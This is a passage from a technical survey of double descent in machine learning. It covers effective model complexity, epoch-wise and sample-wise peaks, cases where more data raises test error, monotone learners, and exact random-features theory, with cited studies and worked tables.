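Neither rule can be exact, because adding label noise, mirroring the images or switching to Adam can move the peak without changing n, K or the number of parameters at a given width.

For translation, it isn't obvious what counts as a sample. The network predicts one token at a time, so each sentence supplies many targets, and each target is a choice among thousands of tokens. Even with one target per sentence, multiplying 160,000 sentences by the vocabulary size gives hundreds of millions, probably far more than the number of parameters at which these Transformers' test error peaked.

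### Effective model complexity

Instead of counting parameters, Nakkiran and colleagues measure what a training procedure can actually fit. A procedure here includes the network, the optimiser, the training time and any regularisation. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n samples is at most ε

where ε is a small number. For a random-features model trained to the end, the EMC is simply the number of features. For a deep network it increases with size and with training time, and it falls if the labels become noisier.

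Their hypothesis concerns any change to the procedure that increases its EMC, such as using a wider network or training for longer:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, the change lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n, the change also lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is close to n, the change may lower or raise it.

Nakkiran's group acknowledge that they haven't defined "sufficiently" and don't yet understand how the width of the critical interval around n depends on the data and the training procedure. The hypothesis allows any result within that interval, so if a network's test error rises with size, one can always say that the network was still inside it.

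The choice of ε, the highest training error at which a network still counts as fitting the data, is also arbitrary. "Deep Double Descent" uses 0.1, which has odd consequences at low noise. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits only the correct labels has a training error of 20%, so it has to memorise half of the wrong ones to count as fitting the data. If only 5% are wrong, it counts as fitting the data before it has memorised any of them.

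Allerbo and Schön point out that calculating the EMC of a large network is usually impractical. It would require adding data until the network could no longer fit it. In practice, researchers check whether the network fits the training set they have.

The hypothesis does predict that any peak in test error should be close to the point where the training error approaches zero, which a researcher can find without looking at the test error. The experiments with noise, augmentation and sample size all confirm this. So does an experiment in which Nakkiran's group kept a ResNet18's width fixed and varied the weight decay from 0 to 0.1. Stronger weight decay lowers the EMC, and the resulting curve looked much like the one for model size.

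The claim about large networks is less secure. Stephenson and Lee note that the test error of linear models can reach a minimum at some finite ratio of parameters to samples and then rise as the ratio increases. This shows that the claim does not follow from the mechanism that produces the peak, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which covers only neural networks and natural data.

Early stopping is another partial exception. If training stops before a network fits its data, its EMC is below n, so its test error should not peak. With the best stopping time, most of the peaks disappeared. But the ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise still showed double descent, and Nakkiran's group left open how optimal early stopping behaves.

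### Double descent during training

Training longer also increases the EMC, so the hypothesis suggests that a single network may pass through the critical interval as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The small network never fitted the data, and its test error fell throughout training. The medium-sized network barely fitted the data, and its test error fell and then rose, as in ordinary overtraining. The large network's test error fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again.

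They found the same pattern with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, and with three kinds of learning-rate schedule. With 10% label noise, the test error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum. However, they saw epoch-wise peaks only when they added label noise. The networks that had a model-wise peak on the original CIFAR-100 labels or on translation had no epoch-wise peak.

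This form of double descent was new to the authors and does not follow from the theory of Advani and Saxe. In that theory, noise does the most harm in the directions that the model learns last, so longer training can't undo the overfitting. For test error to fall a second time, the network must learn something useful late in training.

Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz proposed such an explanation in 2020. As Stephenson and Lee describe it, a linear model learns features of different scales at different times, and each feature has its own trade-off between bias and variance. The test error is the sum of these staggered trade-offs, so it can fall, rise and fall again.

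The formula for the error along a single direction shows this with only two directions. Suppose the rule is equally strong in both and all weights start at zero. One direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and noise of variance 0.8, and the other has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and no noise.

| Training time | Error in the fast, noisy direction | Error in the slow, clean direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
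| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.69 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The error rises between times 0.8 and 5 because the model is fitting the noise in the fast direction and has barely begun to learn the slow one. If the noise variance is below about 0.2, the error never rises. If it is above about 1.6, the final error is higher than the first minimum, so early stopping gives a better model. Stopping at the first minimum gives a worse model than training to the end only when the noise variance is between these values.

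The example also shows Heckel and Yilmaz's remedy of giving each feature its own learning rate. Raising the slow direction's learning rate a hundredfold makes both directions learn at the same speed. The total error then falls to a single minimum of 0.57, lower than anything in the table, before rising to 0.80.

### Testing the explanation in deep networks

Stephenson and Lee built a linear model of the same kind, with noise only in the directions with large eigenvalues. Its test error shows epoch-wise double descent only when p is close to n, where the eigenvalues are most spread out, and the noise is above a certain level. Above a second, higher level, early stopping gives the lowest test error.

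They looked for these two noise levels in ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, using SGD, four widths and ten random seeds for each setting. Without added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. Widths 4 and 32 showed little or no epoch-wise double descent at any noise level. At the standard width of 64, a small peak appeared with 2.5% wrong labels. Up to 5%, the error was lowest at the end of training, but at 10% the first minimum was lower. Early stopping therefore fails only in a fairly narrow range of noise levels. That range also seems to depend on the details of training, since Nakkiran's group had found cases at 10% noise where the final error was lower than the first minimum.

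According to the linear model, very wide networks should have no epoch-wise double descent, but the effect was still strong at width 92, the widest that Stephenson and Lee tried. Their networks may have been too small for the effect to disappear.

To test whether slowly learned features cause the second descent, they removed some of these features from the training images. They rebuilt each image from only the 100 largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images. These tend to be large-scale patterns, so the images lost their fine detail. The network could still fit the training set, but the epoch-wise peak disappeared and the test error got worse, as expected if the missing details were useful and slow to learn. The evidence is indirect, because a deep network does not necessarily learn features in order of their variance.

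In another experiment, they trained the network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation to the values they would reach with endless training. They left the earlier layers unchanged. With this change, the test error had no epoch-wise peak at any noise level from 0 to 40%, and with noisy labels it was lower than after standard training.

Stephenson and Lee call this strictly speaking a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis, because the number of samples the procedure can fit grows past n without a peak in test error. But the hypothesis as Nakkiran's group wrote it allows test error to decrease inside the critical interval, so a curve without a peak does not contradict it. The experiment does refute a stronger and more useful version, in which passing the threshold always produces a peak. The lack of epoch-wise peaks at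 low noise is also evidence against that version.

The success of changing only the last layer suggests that much of the damage from wrong labels happens there. Umar and colleagues found further evidence by comparing networks trained on clean and noisy labels. They used one network's hidden layer to find the image most similar to each test image, then checked how similar the two images were in the other network's hidden layer. In very large networks the hidden layers agreed almost completely, even when one network had learned from moderately noisy labels. But with noisy labels, the final outputs disagreed even between two networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights, and the disagreement grew with the noise. Large networks thus seem to learn nearly the same features with or without wrong labels, and to memorise the wrong labels mostly in how the last layer combines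 those features.

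## When more training data makes a model worse, 2019 onwards

Each new training sample lowers a model's ratio of parameters to samples. If test error peaks at a certain ratio, adding enough data to an overparameterised model must therefore take it through the peak. Researchers had plotted such curves for linear models since 1989, and in 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in deep networks.

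### How the peak moves

More training data lowers most of the curve of test error against model size. It also moves the peak to larger models, because a larger training set takes more parameters to fit. If the peak moves towards a given model's size, the shift can outweigh the general improvement and raise that model's test error.

The earlier formulas for linear regression with Gaussian inputs show how this works. The table gives the part of the test error that comes from fitting noise, as a multiple of the noise variance σ².

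| Parameters, p | 100 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 110 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 190 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Doubling the data sharply lowers the error of the model with 110 parameters, which was close to the peak, and sharply raises the error of the one with 190. The model with 1,000 parameters also fits slightly more noise, but it learns more of the rule from the extra samples. The table doesn't include that improvement.

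### The cost of one more sample

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied this balance in the simplest possible setting, a linear model with 1,000 Gaussian inputs. As before, let r² be the strength of the rule. With fewer samples than parameters, the minimum-norm solution recovers on average a fraction n/p of the rule's weights. For large n and p, this gives

bias² = r²(1 − n/p)²

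variance = r²(n/p)(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n)

Adding training samples lowers the bias, but it can also raise the variance when there are about as many samples as parameters. Near this threshold the variance rises faster than the bias falls, so test error increases. Statisticians usually expect more data to reduce the variance. One part of the variance arises because different training sets cover different directions, and another is fitted noise.

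One more sample gives the model one more direction in which to learn, which lowers the error by about r²/p. It also raises the error from fitted noise by about σ²p/(p − n)². The two are equal at

n = p(1 − σ/r)

and from there up to the threshold, every added sample makes the model worse on average. With 1,000 parameters, the harmful range starts at about 550 samples for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and at about 900 for a ratio of 100, so cleaner data shrink it.

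The average error can mislead near n = p, where a few training sets produce very large errors. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, therefore worked out how the error varies across training sets. Under certain assumptions, they could compare confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes to confirm that more data hurts.

### Translation and image networks

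Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate from German to English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. They measured test error as perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. Training on 18,000 sentences gave lower test error at most model sizes, but the error peaked at a larger size. At some sizes between the two peaks, the network trained on 4.5 times as much data had the higher test error. When they fixed the model size and varied the number of sentences, two Transformers of different sizes each had a range in which more data raised test error. They added no label noise in any of these experiments.

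All the Transformers trained for 80,000 steps, so those with 18,000 sentences made fewer passes through their data. This probably made the larger set harder to fit and helped shift the peak. The effect is consistent with the effective-complexity hypothesis, which treats training time as one factor that sets the threshold. But because the number of passes also changed, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the number of samples.

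The effect was weaker for images. Nakkiran's group trained five-layer convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. For one range of widths, doubling the data did not reduce test error, and for another, even quadrupling it did not. More data lowered the error curve but also shifted its peak toward wider networks, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Much smaller and much larger networks did benefit from the extra data. The image experiments therefore show only that more data can fail to help, and the group's evidence that it can harm deep networks comes from the translation experiments.

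In both kinds of experiment, the networks trained without early stopping. When training stopped at the best time instead, the Transformers trained on 18,000 sentences did better at every model size than those trained on fewer. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt with such early stopping, although they knew of no reason why it could not.

When the experiment was repeated with a random-features model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, test error formed a ridge where the number of training samples (n) equaled the number of features (p). A model with 1,000 features showed sample-wise double descent, meaning that its test error fell, rose and then fell again as training samples were added.

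### Two peaks in one curve

In the early linear models, the number of parameters p equals the input dimension d, so a peak in test error at n = p training samples is also a peak at n = d. In a network with hidden units, p and d can be very different. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* that the test error of a single network can peak at both n = d and n = p.

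When a large random-features model learns a linear rule twice as strong as the noise, its calculated test error peaks only where the number of training samples (n) equals the number of parameters (p). When the noise is five times as strong as the rule, a second peak appears where n equals the number of inputs (d). Networks with three trained layers and 196 inputs showed the same two peaks. The peak at n = d cannot appear in a model-wise curve, which plots error against network size, because enlarging the network changes neither n nor d.

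The explanation starts from the hidden units. For Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, a hidden unit's output behaves like the sum of a linear function of the inputs and a remainder that acts like random noise. The linear share of the output is

(average slope of the activation function)² / (average squared output)

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest, so its average slope is 1/2. Its average squared output is also 1/2, which makes the linear share 0.5. The share is about 0.92 for tanh, 1 for a linear unit, and 0 for the absolute value, whose positive and negative slopes cancel.

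The linear part can vary in only d directions, so its smallest eigenvalue is lowest when n = d. In a purely linear network, this would make the test error peak there. Otherwise, the nonlinear part adds to the small eigenvalues and keeps them away from zero, as a ridge penalty would. The peak at n = d is then softer and visible only when the noise is strong. The nonlinear part can vary in p directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of the whole hidden layer reaches zero only at n = p.

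| | Peak at n = d | Peak at n = p |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the error | Noise in the targets | Noise in the targets and the random first layer |
| Without noise in the targets | Disappears | Remains |
| With more strongly nonlinear units | Shrinks | Grows |
| With a weight penalty | Hardly changes | Shrinks |
| With the average of ten networks | Hardly changes | Shrinks |
| During training | Forms early | Forms late |

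A weight penalty has little effect when the number of training samples n equals the input dimension d, because the nonlinear part of the activation function already acts as one. Averaging the predictions of several networks removes differences due to their random first layers, but the networks all learn from the same noisy targets and fit much of the same noise, which remains in the average.

The peak at n = d occurs away from the interpolation threshold, the point where the model can only just fit its training set. In one of the examples, p is 10 times d, so at n = d the model has ten times as many parameters as samples and can easily fit them all. Rising test error with more data therefore doesn't prove that the model is at that threshold.

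The peaks are sometimes less distinct on real data. For random-features models trained on reduced MNIST digits, both peaks stayed in place. But fully trained networks on CIFAR-10 with very noisy targets had a broad region of high error below n = d instead of one clear peak, and the other peak grew less than proportionally to p. With tanh units, d'Ascoli and colleagues distinguished two peaks below n = d, which they relate to unequal variation in the inputs. In a linear regression with 30 inputs, half of which have ten times the variance of the others, the error peaks at 15 samples and again at 30. Other researchers have shown that inputs can be designed to produce any number of such peaks.

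### An analog circuit with 32 adjustable parts

Parameters cannot easily be added to a physical device, so the number of training samples is the natural quantity to vary. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues used a network of 32 transistors that act as adjustable resistors. Two input voltages encode a point in a circle, and the difference between two output voltages classifies it. During training, each transistor adjusts its own conductance using only the voltages around it, without a digital processor.

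Dillavou and colleagues trained the circuit to separate two classes divided by a straight line. They used between 1 and 64 training samples, flipped 7% of the training labels, and averaged over up to several hundred runs. As they added samples, the share of wrong classifications on test data fell steadily, but the test error measured by a version of the squared hinge loss, which the circuit's training reduces, rose to a peak at about five samples. With so few points to fit, the circuit could fit them all only by changing its output sharply between neighbouring inputs, so its wrong answers were wrong by a large margin.

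The test error peaked only with a modified training method. Normally the training signal weakens as the error shrinks, until imperfections in the components mask it. The modified method keeps the signal strong and shortens each adjustment instead. Without this change, the training error was more than 2,000 times higher and the test error had no peak, which is further evidence that the peak requires a nearly exact fit.

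Five samples for 32 parameters is a ratio of 6.4 parameters per sample, whereas theory for large classifiers puts the threshold at 1/2. Dillavou and colleagues simulated tiny digital networks with a fixed first layer on the same task. These peaked at a ratio of about 2, which suggests that having only two inputs accounts for part of the gap. Networks with 7 or 8 trained parameters best matched the circuit. A conductance cannot be negative, so the circuit may need two transistors to replace one ordinary weight, and the limited range of each transistor acts as regularisation. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

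### Other ways in which more data can hurt

A learning curve, which plots test error against the number of samples, can also rise for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Loog and Viering distinguish the peak from dipping, in which the error reaches its lowest value at some finite number of samples and never gets that low again, even with unlimited data.

Dipping requires a model that cannot express the best rule and a training method that minimises something other than the test error. Least-squares classifiers, for example, are trained to output exactly +1 or −1, so a point far on the correct side of the boundary, with an output of 10, still adds a large error. With more data, such points can move the boundary away from the position that classifies the most inputs correctly.

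The error can also rise when training and testing use the same measure. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) gives several examples in which it rises and later falls. This can happen even in a model with a single weight w, which predicts w times the input. Suppose the target is always 1, and the input is 0.1 in 999 of 1,000 cases and 1 in the remaining case. Least squares on the common samples alone gives w = 10. One rare sample among a few common ones pulls w down to nearly 1, because its input is ten times as large, and then almost every prediction is wrong. As the training set grows, it becomes more likely to contain a rare sample, but at first there are too few common ones to outweigh it. The average test error rises from 0.082 with one sample to 0.096 with 70, and eventually falls to 0.074. Because the model has only one parameter, the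 threshold at n = 1 cannot explain a rise that lasts until n = 70.

Regularisation does not reliably prevent this kind of rise, and it made matters worse in some of the experiments that Viering and Loog review. It can even cause a rise if the model's starting assumption is right. For example, a method that estimates a coin's chance of heads might initially treat every value as equally likely. Before any flips it predicts 1/2, which is correct for a fair coin. After one flip it predicts 1/3 or 2/3, so its expected error increases.

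### How common badly behaved curves are

In 2022, Mohr and colleagues published a database of learning curves for 20 classification methods on 246 data sets. They concluded that the large majority of the curves were well behaved and did not peak. Yan, Mohr and Viering reached a less reassuring conclusion in *LCDB 1.1* (2025), using a new version of the database with four times as many sample sizes. Their main analysis covers 72 carefully chosen data sets. They averaged each curve over 25 repetitions, compared all pairs of sample sizes instead of only neighbouring ones, and corrected strictly for the number of comparisons.

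| Shape of the curve | Share of curves |
|---|---|
| Error rises significantly somewhere | 11.1% |
| Error rises, or its improvement speeds up | 14.3% |
| Peaking | 4.4% |
| Dipping | 7.1% |

The often-quoted figure of 14% therefore includes curves on which more data always helps but the gains do not steadily diminish. The statistical test can produce up to 5% false positives in the worst case, so the overall peaking rate of 4.4% does not by itself establish that peaks occur in these data.

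The evidence is better for individual methods. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the classifier that Vallet and his co-authors used in 1989, had badly behaved curves 37.7% of the time, and its peak occurred where the number of samples roughly equalled the number of input dimensions. Rescaling the inputs made no difference. Neural networks had badly behaved curves 27.9% of the time, but standardising the inputs largely solved the problem, and some of their peaks came from an interaction between batch size and the number of samples. The rate was only 1.5% for decision trees and 3.0% for random forests. A support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel had the highest rate, 58.1%, and most of its problems were dipping.

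These rates apply to small and medium-sized tables of data and to methods run with default settings. Yan and colleagues did not test whether tuning those settings would remove the problem, and they do not know what causes many of the badly behaved curves.

### Methods whose error never rises

Researchers call a learning method monotone if more training data never increases its error, averaged over training sets. The guarantee concerns the average because any particular new sample can be misleading. A model that ignores its data meets this guarantee because its error is constant, so the useful question is whether a method can meet it and still learn well.

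Estimating an average is the simplest case in which more data helps. Loog, Viering and Mey proved that if a model predicts new values by the mean of n old ones, its expected squared error always falls as n grows. For values with variance σ², the excess error is σ²/n. Maximum likelihood is the standard method of fitting a model, and it chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. In their surveys, Loog and Viering asked whether its error also always falls with more data when the model can express the true distribution.

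In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) proved that the estimators' excess logarithmic loss never rises as samples are added, for Gaussian distributions with unknown variances and correlations and for Gamma distributions. Logarithmic loss penalises a model for giving low probability to what actually happens. For a single Gaussian variable with a known mean, their formula gives an excess that falls by a smaller amount with each new sample, from 0.82 with three samples to 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five. Versions of the AI model GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs, and Sellke and Yin wrote the prompts and checked the results.

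This result also covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, where the squared error peaks at n = p. The two findings are compatible because, with d variables, the expected loss is infinite until n exceeds d + 1. The theorem therefore describes only the side of the peak where the error falls as n grows.

A more general approach is to wrap an existing classifier in a rule for when to update it. In the earliest version, as Viering and Loog describe it, the rule compares the model trained on more data with the best earlier model, using samples kept out of training, and replaces the earlier model only if the new one is significantly better. An ideal rule of this kind would turn a peak into a plateau, because it would keep the model from before the peak until a better one appeared.

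The rule slows learning. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 5% of inputs, the rule needs about 1,350 samples that it cannot use for training to detect an improvement of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer, it discards real improvements along with the harmful updates. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, since the comparison can go wrong by chance.

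Later work reduced this drawback, at least in theory. In 2021, Mhammedi designed two methods that set aside no data. They require that the class of models not be too flexible, as measured by Rademacher complexity. He argued that one of them learns no more slowly than ordinary training because its error bound matches the known limit, but error bounds may differ from actual errors. In 2022, Bousquet and colleagues proved that, when error is measured as the share of wrong answers, any classifier can be converted into a monotone one, whose expected error never rises with more training data.

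That measure can never exceed 1, whereas squared error has no upper limit. Loog and Viering left open whether any monotone regression method also reaches the lowest possible error with unlimited data. In some linear settings, the best weight penalty is known to give a monotone curve.

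## Exact theory of the second descent, 2019 onwards

The basic least-squares formulas explain why more data can hurt a model of fixed size, but they are a poor guide to how large a model should be. Each weight in these formulas belongs to one input, so raising the number of weights, p, also adds inputs, and the rule to be learned depends on all of them. Models with 10 and 200 weights are therefore fitted to different tasks.

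For a fixed number of samples, the excess error is therefore lowest at p = 0, where there is no rule to learn. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the excess error is higher beyond the threshold. With a rule of strength r² = 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, it falls to a minimum of about 0.69 at p/n = 1.8, then climbs back towards 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

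A theory of the second descent has to keep the task fixed as the model grows, just as the images and labels stay the same when engineers enlarge an image network. Two groups found a way to do this in 2019.

### Hiding part of the rule

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, fixed a rule that depends on D independent Gaussian features and let the linear model see only p of them, picked at random. On average the model sees a fraction p/D of the rule. The hidden features still influence the targets, and because they are unrelated to the visible ones, the model cannot tell their influence from noise. Its effective noise is therefore

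v = σ² + r²(1 − p/D)

which falls as the model grows. Putting v into the least-squares formulas gives the average test error, including the noise in new targets:

v × [1 + p/(n − p − 1)] when p ≤ n − 2

r²(p/D)(1 − n/p) + v × [1 + n/(p − n − 1)] when p ≥ n + 2

In between, the average is infinite. These formulas are exact for any number of samples. The table shows their values for an example with 40 samples, 100 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

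| Visible features, p | Effective noise, v | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0.66 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.62 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The curve has no first descent because each random feature explains only 1% of the rule, which reduces the error by less than estimating another weight increases it. Beyond the threshold, the error falls until the model includes every feature. The full model recovers a fraction n/D of the rule and adds σ²n/(D − n − 1) of error by fitting noise, so it beats a model with no features if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here the required ratio is about 1.7, and the actual ratio is 25.

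The result depends on choosing features without knowing which matter most. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also considered adding features in order of importance. If the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the best 14 features give a test error of about 0.12 in the same example, while all 100 still give 0.67. The second descent is useful when there are many individually weak features and nobody knows which ones to keep.

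They found the same pattern in a second, noise-free model that fits functions on a circle using a random subset of waves. The waves left out of the model act as noise.

### How fast the useful features arrive

Hastie and colleagues studied the same idea for large n and p, with an unlimited supply of features. They supposed that the hidden fraction of the rule shrinks as

(1 + p/n)^(−a)

When a is large, the first features already capture most of the rule. For r² = 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the table gives the lowest excess error on each side of the threshold.

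| a | Best model with p < n | Best model with p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.99, at p/n ≈ 0.1 | 0.87, at p/n ≈ 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.44, at p/n ≈ 0.4 | 0.70, at p/n ≈ 1.9 |

So the best model lies beyond the threshold if the signal is stronger than the noise and useful features are added slowly as the model grows. When the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is above 1, it is sufficient that a is at most 1 + 1/SNR. In that case some model above the threshold beats a constant output of zero, and no model below it does. When the SNR is 1 or less, no model above the threshold beats the constant zero output, whatever the value of a.

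Even in the favourable cases the error eventually rises again, because every new feature adds a direction that the data may not cover. Hastie and colleagues removed this late rise by changing how the features relate to one another. In their latent-space model, the target depends on d hidden variables, and each visible feature is a noisy mixture of those variables. A new feature then brings another measurement of the same few quantities. If half of each feature's variance is noise, the part of the rule that p features cannot recover is

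r²/(1 + p/d)

With 20 hidden variables, that is about 5% of the rule at 400 features and 0.5% at 4,000. In their calculations and simulations, test error fell steadily as p grew beyond n and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

The two models differ in which input directions the rule depends on. In the latent-space model, it depends on the few directions in which the inputs vary most, and those directions stand out more as p grows. If the rule depends equally on all directions, the test error rises again, as it does for independent inputs. Real data often resemble the latent-space model, which is a reason to take the second descent seriously in practice, but the descent is a property of the data and not of linear regression.

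Similar results hold for classification. In *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis analysed classifiers that use only p of the available features. When the share of the true rule captured by those features grew in proportion to p, the lowest error lay beyond the threshold at every signal-to-noise ratio they plotted. The positions of both the peak and the minimum depended on how they generated the data.

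### Random features with three growing sizes

The latent-space model is close to a real but simple neural network, one with a random first layer. Each hidden unit's output in that network has a linear part and a noise-like remainder, and replacing the remainder with independent noise gives the latent-space model.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved the random-features model itself. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. They let p, n and d all go to infinity while holding two ratios fixed:

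- p/d, the number of hidden units per input dimension
- n/d, the number of samples per input dimension

Linear regression has only one ratio because p equals d. Here, raising p/d enlarges the network without changing the data or the rule, and doesn't require hiding any features.

Let r² be the strength of the linear part of the rule and q the strength of its nonlinear part. The excess error approaches

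r²B + (σ² + q)V + q

where B and V depend on the two ratios, the activation function and the ridge penalty. The nonlinear part appears twice. With so few samples and hidden units per dimension, the network learns none of it, so it remains as an error of q and also disturbs training exactly as noise would. Mei and Montanari checked this with 300 samples, 100 inputs and three different targets: a linear rule with noise of variance 0.5, and two noiseless rules with a quadratic part of the same strength. The three error curves were nearly identical.

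As the penalty goes to zero, they proved that

- B and V are both infinite at p = n
- B and V both fall without interruption as p grows beyond n

The second descent continues to infinite width, without the late rise seen in the linear models. Mei and Montanari proved this for a fixed positive penalty that shrinks to zero only after the network has become infinitely large. They expect the minimum-norm solution to give the same error, but they did not prove it.

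### When the widest network is best

An error that falls beyond the threshold need not fall below the error of a small network. Take ReLU units and twice as many samples as inputs. For a linear rule, the formulas give an infinitely wide network without a penalty an excess error of

0.07r² + 0.42σ²

That is less than r², the error of a network with no hidden units, unless the noise is more than about 2.2 times as strong as the rule. Above that noise level, the widest network does worse than one with no hidden units. Advani and Saxe's simulations show the same result at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01.

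Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula over many penalties and network sizes, and always found the lowest error at infinite width. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, an infinitely wide network does best with no penalty, so it fits its training data almost exactly. Below that ratio, some penalty reduces the error.

Their expression for the critical ratio looks complicated but simplifies to

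strength of the activation's linear part / strength of its nonlinear remainder

For a ReLU, the linear part has a strength of 0.25 and the remainder 0.091, which gives a critical ratio of about 2.75. For tanh, which is closer to linear, the critical ratio is above 10. The critical ratio does not depend on the number of samples.

This happens because the remainders of the hidden units act as a ridge penalty, like the memorising part of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel method. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. For a ReLU, the strength of the penalty is 1/2.75, or about 0.36. The best penalty is 1/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 5 the best penalty is 0.2, so the network is already over-penalised and any further penalty makes it worse. At a ratio of 1 the best penalty is 1, so some added penalty helps.

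### Which part of the error diverges

In linear regression with every feature visible, only the variance becomes infinite at p = n, but in Mei and Montanari's model the bias does too. They illustrated this with a noiseless linear rule and three samples per input dimension. The test error still peaked at p = n, and by their definition all of it was bias.

This happens because they averaged the network's output only over the noise in the targets. The training inputs and the random first layer stayed fixed, so any error due to an unlucky first layer counted as bias. The result would be odd if bias measured only what a model cannot express, as it is supposed to, because a larger network can express more.

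d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, averaged over the random ingredients one after another and recorded the variance that each step removed:

1. Averaging over the noise in the targets removes the noise variance.
2. Averaging over the random first layer removes the initialisation variance.
3. Averaging over the training inputs removes the sampling variance.

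The rest of the error is bias. The first two variances are infinite at p = n and fall as p increases further. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite, with a kink at p = n, and are constant beyond it. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that lacks a full mathematical justification, but simulations with only 200 inputs agreed closely with the results.

When the sources of randomness are averaged over in sequence, the order affects the answer. Suppose a network's error is the product of two coin flips, each +1 or −1, one representing the training data and the other the initial weights. If we fix the data and average over the weights, the average error is zero, so the weights seem to cause all the variance. It is also zero if we fix the weights and average over the data, which makes the data seem to cause all of it. In fact, all the variance comes from the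 interaction between the two.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, therefore gave such joint effects a term of their own. For two ingredients, the interaction is

total variance − variance due to the weights alone − variance due to the data alone

where the variance due to the weights alone is the variance that remains after averaging over all possible data, and vice versa. They proved that only one such decomposition treats all ingredients alike and still adds up correctly. In the example with the coins, it assigns the whole variance to the interaction.

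Separating the data into inputs and target noise gives seven possible variance terms for the random-features model. Two are always zero, and only two of the other five become infinite at p = n: the interaction of the first layer and inputs, and the interaction of the first layer, inputs and noise. The bias never increases with width when the penalty is zero.

The other studies had calculated the same quantities but named them differently. For example, an earlier decomposition by Brady Neal and colleagues attributed everything that diverges to optimisation, which in this model means the random first layer.

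| Decomposition | Interaction of first layer and inputs | Interaction of first layer, inputs and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | Part of the bias | Part of the variance |
| Neal and colleagues | Variance due to optimisation | Variance due to optimisation |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Initialisation variance | Noise variance |
| Adlam and Pennington | A separate term | A separate term |

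The size of the peak is not in dispute, but the names given to its sources matter to anyone who wants to reduce it. Averaging over many first layers removes this peak, which it would not do if the peak came from the data alone.

### A peak without label noise

The random-features model has a peak even when the labels contain no noise, because the interaction between its first layer and the training inputs contributes to test error independently of label noise. A linear model that sees every feature has no peak in this case. The difference comes from the part of each hidden unit's output that is not linear in the inputs.

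To reproduce a linear rule, the output weights have to combine the linear parts of the hidden units in the right proportions. The same weights also add up the units' nonlinear parts, which do not cancel when the number of units is finite. The leftover is a fixed function of the inputs once the first layer is drawn, but it acts as noise on the training set. Near p = n, the matrix of hidden-unit activations has a singular value close to zero, and least squares divides the leftover by it.

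A different first layer would produce a different leftover, and different inputs would change which direction is dangerous, so the error depends on the combination of first layer and inputs. Noise in the targets goes through the same division, so it raises a peak that is already there. Adlam and Pennington relate this to the experiments on deep networks in which added label noise made the peak more pronounced.

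Beyond the threshold, the network spreads both kinds of noise over more hidden units, and the noise averages out. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that the initialisation variance falls in inverse proportion to the width, as Geiger's group had argued for deep networks, but some of the noise variance remains at any width. They conclude that the whole benefit of going beyond the threshold comes from reducing these two variances.

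This second descent differs from the one in the hidden-features model, where a larger model has access to more of the rule and so has more to learn from. In the random-features model, extra units beyond p = n provide no new information about the rule and only make the network less dependent on chance. A falling error curve does not show which effect causes the improvement, and in a practical network both could well contribute.

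### Peaks placed by design

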